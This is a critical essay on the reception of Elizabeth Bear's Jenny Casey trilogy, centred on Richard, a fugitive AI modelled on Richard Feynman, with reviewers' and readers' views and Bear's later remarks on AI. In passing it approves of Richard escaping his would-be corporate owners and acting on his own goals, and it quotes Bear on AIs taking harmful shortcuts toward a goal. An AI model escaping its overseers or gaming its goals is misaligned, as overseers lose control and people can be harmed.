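The first reviewers of *Hammered* hardly noticed Richard. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer, writing in November 2004, six weeks before the book came out, described internet warfare, a virtual-reality project and Casey's half-manufactured nervous system, but did not mention that an AI gets into all three. Dunsany appears in the review only as an ex-convict who befriends the heroine. The reviewer also complained that only Casey has a sense of humour, which is odd because the AI imitates Feynman, who was known for his humour.

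Matthew Cheney wrote about the novel at much greater length on The Mumpsimus in March 2005 but did not mention Richard or Dunsany. He was interested in Casey as a narrator and in the small changes Bear makes to familiar science fiction. He heard echoes of *Blade Runner*, *RoboCop* and "The Ship Who Sang", Anne McCaffrey's story about a disabled girl who becomes the brain of a starship. Cheney thought all the other viewpoints related to some part of Casey's past, a reading that does not fit a fugitive program very well.

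Romie Stott reviewed all three volumes for Reflection's Edge and gave Richard more space each time. In the review of *Hammered*, Stott listed artificial intelligences among stock cyberpunk ingredients, alongside hackers and drug trafficking, and remarked that the novel had everything in the role-playing game *Shadowrun*. In the review of *Scardown*, Stott mentioned "a brilliant AI physicist" who helps Casey, as do a gangster and a Chinese poet. Stott gave Richard his own paragraph in the review of *Worldwired* and advised readers who hated the character to consider skipping the book.

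Richard does less in *Hammered* than in the later books, and reviewers may also have been avoiding spoilers. Stott's list also suggests that a reviewer in 2004 could take an AI loose in a computer network for granted, because such AIs had been standard in cyberpunk since William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). Richard is unusual mostly because of what becomes of him later, which reviewers of the first volume could not have known.

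### The likeness to Feynman

In July 2006, Russ Allbery wrote that he could see the appeal of an AI based on Feynman but found Richard, the one in *Hammered*, "a bit fanboyish". He added that Feynman had died too recently, and that he had read too much about the man to be comfortable with him as a fictional character, even at one remove.

These are separate complaints. Allbery excuses the fannishness by suggesting that the hero worship could be Dunsany's. That works within the story but does not fully excuse Bear, whose dedication suggests that she shared the hero worship.

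Dunsany doesn't help answer the other complaint. Feynman had been dead for less than seventeen years when *Hammered* came out, and many people who had known him were still alive. In the novel he has been dead for seventy-four years and is a historical figure, so the characters have no reason to share Allbery's discomfort. That discomfort also depended on how much Allbery knew about Feynman. Martin Wisse, who called the physicist a mathematician in his review of *Hammered* on his site Cloggie, had no trouble with the likeness.

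A week after his first review, Allbery wrote about *Worldwired*. He praised Bear's use of body language and did not repeat either complaint. Her characters sit, touch, hug and move in ways he could picture, and he was amused that even the AI did. Richard has no body, so his gestures must be part of the imitation. They probably also make him easier to like, both for readers and for the people he talks to.

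### Does Richard solve the plot?

Wisse thought that cyberpunk writers are always tempted to use an AI as a *deus ex machina*, a character or device that turns up from outside the story to solve its problems, but that Bear mostly avoids this. Stott, however, wrote that Richard occasionally acts as "an omniscient author surrogate".

Wisse was writing about *Hammered* and Stott about *Worldwired*, and each judgement suits its book. In *Hammered*, Richard gets information by breaking into systems and can miss things, such as the Trojan in Casey's implants, which he still hasn't found on the last page. In *Worldwired*, he advises nearly everyone and links the separate storylines.

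Even so, "omniscient" is a little strong for the Richard of the third book, whose network can fail. One Goodreads reader recounts that the entire worldwire goes down around the time of the United Nations hearing, in what looks like a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a network with traffic. Richard's enemies can apparently silence him for a time. Another reader says that Richard and his "associated subentities" struggle against some enemies and come out far stronger. A third complains that a Chinese AI appears from nowhere, so Richard is not the only machine mind by the end.

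The charge of *deus ex machina* would be most serious in *Scardown*, where the nanotech under Richard's control limits the damage from the asteroid just after it lands. In his review, Wisse admired the steady build-up to the catastrophe and the long final stretch about its consequences, but he mentioned Richard only in a list of returning characters. I doubt the charge would be justified. Bear had prepared the nanotech since *Hammered*, and last-minute rescues in fiction usually leave the heroes better off than this one does, with Toronto destroyed and Leah Castaign dead.

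Robert Tilendis, in Green Man Review, classed the trilogy as human-centred hard science fiction, in which the technology is essential but "the solutions are human solutions". That description fits the hearings, but not the climate or the peace settlement, for which the humans agreed to remedies that Richard had designed.

### Readers on Richard

Ordinary readers have written more about Richard than the early reviewers did, and they disagree about whether there is too much of him. About 70% of the roughly 1,150 Goodreads ratings for *Worldwired* are four or five stars, though these don't show what readers thought of the AI. One reader was sorry to part from "Jenny and Richard". Carolyn F., who took months to finish the book, found him increasingly irritating.

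Ben Leach, writing in November 2025, loved the AI in *Hammered* but felt lost by the third volume, because Richard speaks to so many characters inside their heads that Leach could hardly tell what was happening where. The novelist Tamora Pierce, who admired *Worldwired*, also had trouble keeping track of its characters and plots. Some of this confusion follows from Bear's premise. In most novels, readers can track who knows what by who is in the room, which is harder when one character is in every room at once.

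Several readers were pleased that Richard is friendly. Laure Reminick liked the book's positive view of artificial intelligence, "with side trips to potential downsides". In December 2024, Hunter Smith was glad that for once the AI "wasn't necessarily evil".

Stefanie, who reviewed the book in 2023, paid more attention to PanChina's objection. She explained that the worldwire lets Richard monitor the Earth as well as repair it, and that not everyone is happy about this. She found the ideas about different forms of AI interesting but the politics boring, and she felt distant from the characters because Bear tends not to show the most dramatic events directly. Her complaint matters to anyone trying to judge Richard, because a scene like the decision to release the nanotech could have made his position clearer.

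Readers have also begun to see the books as period pieces. In June 2025 Nicole Finch wrote that the trilogy seemed "very of its time" because it reminded her of a time when people around her were always writing about nanotechnology and the singularity. In 2022 Jill Carroll compared the trilogy's tone and complexity with those of newer series by Ann Leckie and Martha Wells, and ranked Leckie's first. Both of those series have machine narrators, while Bear gave the first-person narration to Casey, so readers see Richard mostly as other people see him.

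### Free will and loyalty

Tilendis regretted that the question of Richard's free will "never really crystallizes", and found the vagueness perfectly in character but a missed opportunity. It certainly suits a copy of Feynman, who had little patience with philosophers.

Bear shows Richard making choices, such as turning down citizenship, and these are good evidence that he can refuse people. They do not settle whether he is free in a deeper sense, because Dunsany gave him the personality that leads him to refuse. People do not choose their temperaments either, so this may be no worse a problem for Richard than for anyone else. But Tilendis is right that the novels do not pursue the question.

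The obedient AI that Unitek wanted would have been the obvious way to explore the question, because readers could have compared a mind that cannot refuse with one that can. The Chinese AI might have allowed the same comparison, but if Smith is right that it comes out of nowhere, it appears too late to help much.

In Strange Horizons, Claire Brialey called Richard "the ghost in the machine" and wrote that he holds the key to much of what may become possible and has a part in deciding whose side the other characters are on. This fits the actions of the characters who know him well. Dunsany broke the law for him, Castaign deceived Valens for him, and the Chinese pilot who had been in contact with him later testified for Canada.

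It fits the politicians and officers less well, since Frye, Valens and Riel all change course mainly for other reasons. Brialey's more limited claim that Richard "helps" to determine loyalties is about right.

### Valens and the military

Most critics agree that Frederick Valens seems better as readers get to know him. Wisse called him the villain of *Hammered*, the spider in the web, but even then didn't find him entirely black and white. The sequel gave him a granddaughter in the pilot programme and, in Wisse's view, made him more than a patriot who would sacrifice anything for his country. A Goodreads reader described his redemption in *Worldwired* as partial.

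"Partial" seems right. Cheney's view of Valens softened as he read, and he asked himself why he assumed that people who work for governments and corporations in such books must be evil. That is a good question, but the Trojan shows that Casey was right not to trust Valens with her body.

Opinions of the other antagonists were harsher. Cheney kept expecting Casey's sister Barbara to burst into an evil cackle, and Allbery found the villains of *Hammered* slightly clichéd. Richard's escape is easy to approve of because his would-be owners are people like Barbara and Alberta Holmes. Bear would have set the reader a harder problem if they had been decent.

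### Disability and the scholars

Casey's health improves greatly over the trilogy, and readers disagreed about the change. One Goodreads reader enjoyed seeing her in top form in *Worldwired*, with the nanotech in her body keeping her healthy. Leach thought the recovery had spoiled her as a character, because she still had special powers but no longer had serious limitations.

Bear later made a similar objection to other people's fiction. *MetaFilter's writers are going to get it wrong, and that's okay* (2014) quotes a guest column in which she warned that miracle cures "rob disability of its narrative power" and encourage the idea that people with a disability somehow deserve it. The cure in *Worldwired* comes close to the kind she warned about. In its favour, Casey keeps her metal hand, and Allbery noted that the enhanced characters still suffer from hypersensitivity and too much physical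 energy. The cure also has a drawback that Leach did not mention. The nanotech network that keeps Casey well also connects her to Richard, so she now depends on him instead of the army's doctors.

Scholars have paid the trilogy little attention, and there seems to be no scholarly study devoted to Richard. Tania Honey's thesis on cyborgs and Milda Danytė's article on Canada both discuss him, but he is not the main subject of either. *Disability in Science Fiction*, a collection edited by Kathryn Allan, would have been a natural place for an essay on Casey. The reviewer for Strange Horizons named John Varley, Elizabeth Moon and Robert Silverberg among the authors the collection covers, but not Bear.

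### Bear on machine minds since 2005

Bear has said little about Richard since the trilogy, but she has continued to write about machine minds. She won a Hugo for "Tideline", a story from the point of view of a war machine that makes funeral necklaces out of salvaged stone. In her Lightspeed interview she predicted that over the next ten years science fiction would move away from the singularity and towards bioengineering, both of which appear in the trilogy.

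Bear's White Space series, which began with *Ancestral Night*, returns to AI in a distant future. Singer, the mind of a salvage ship, is one of the heroine's business partners. Bear talked mainly about government when she discussed the novel with Publishers Weekly in 2019. She argued that top-down hierarchies work badly in a crisis, and said she had once advised Microsoft on distributed ways of governing. In *Elizabeth Bear Interviewed at Clarkesworld* (2025), a short notice in her newsletter, she invited advance orders for the latest White Space novel, *The Folded Sky*.

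Bear spoke most directly about AI in *Interview with Elizabeth Bear (ANCESTRAL NIGHT)* (2020), a conversation with Jonathan Thornton. When Thornton mentioned the Casey books in a question about cyborgs, Bear answered that people already live cybernetic lives, with pacemakers, artificial hips and a phone in every pocket. She joked that she would not put anything designed by Elon Musk inside her skull. Casey's trouble with her own implants also had a lot to do with who supplied them.

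Bear also told Thornton that she had been thinking about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs make most of a civilisation's decisions because they have more processing power. She was interested in how badly this could go wrong. She said an AI given a goal will find a way to reach it, and may take shortcuts that people find "unsurvivable or reprehensible". She did not want the AIs in her new books simply to fix everything.

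Bear was talking about White Space, so reading her warning as a verdict on Richard would be unfair. It applies better to the tame AI that Unitek ordered, which would have pursued whatever goal Holmes or Valens gave it. Richard chooses his own goals and can reconsider them. Still, *Worldwired* comes fairly close to letting an AI fix everything, with one mind repairing the oceans and drafting the peace. Bear also told Thornton that "everybody's utopia is somebody else's dystopia", and she had already written an example in 2005, in which PanChina complains to the United Nations about the machines that are saving its climate.
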